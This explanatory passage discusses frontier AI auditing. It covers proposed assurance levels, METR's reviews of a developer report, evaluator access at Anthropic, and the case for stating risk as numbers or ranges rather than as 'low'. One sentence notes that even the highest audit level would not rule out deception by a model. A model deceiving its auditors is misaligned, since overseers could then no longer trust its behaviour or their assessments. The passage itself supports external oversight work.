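*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can support. At the lower levels, auditors examine a particular system and rely more on information from the company. At higher levels, they rely less on what the company tells them and examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes decisions about safety.

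Level 1 is the best current practice, and the proposal recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. Level 2, which uses more private information and relies less on the company's statements, is a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but that would not by itself rule out deception by a model.

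METR's two reviews of the August report show why the grade would be useful. Both agreed that risk was low, but one team had only the company's report, while the other also had extensive private data. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It hopes to close the gap between what outsiders and its own staff understand about its systems.

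Better access should help auditors find hazards, but nobody has measured how much DR falls between Level 1 and Level 2, so an assurance level does not give a detection rate. The proposal also recommends that audit findings state the conditions under which they are valid and expire automatically when those conditions change. A developer could do the same with a posterior risk, for example by withdrawing the figure after a major model update.

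### Are numbers worth giving?

The main reason to use numbers is that they expose assumptions. In the biology example, the developer had to state a prior and a miss rate, and a critic could dispute either one and see how much the risk estimate changed. With only the word "low", two people who disagree about a risk may disagree about the evidence or just about what "low" means.

Numbers also make it possible to check a developer's record. If the developer gave a posterior risk of 8 percent for each of 100 releases, about eight should prove hazardous. Nobody can check a series of "low" ratings this way. The check would be slow and incomplete, because developers release few models near a threshold and some missed hazards may never come to light.

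The objection is that numbers can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. The 8 percent in the biology example came from a test and a guess about the prior, and the figure doesn't show how much it depends on each. The survey that METR criticised shows that even a real count can be weak evidence. People may also focus on a single figure more than on the argument behind it, especially if a regulator or manager turns it into a target.

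This objection is strongest against single figures. If the prior could reasonably be anywhere from 10 to 60 percent, the developer can report a posterior risk of 2 to 23 percent and explain that most of the uncertainty comes from the prior. This range is imprecise but more informative than "low". If the developer would release the model at 2 percent but not at 23 percent, the range also shows that the trial has not settled whether to release it.
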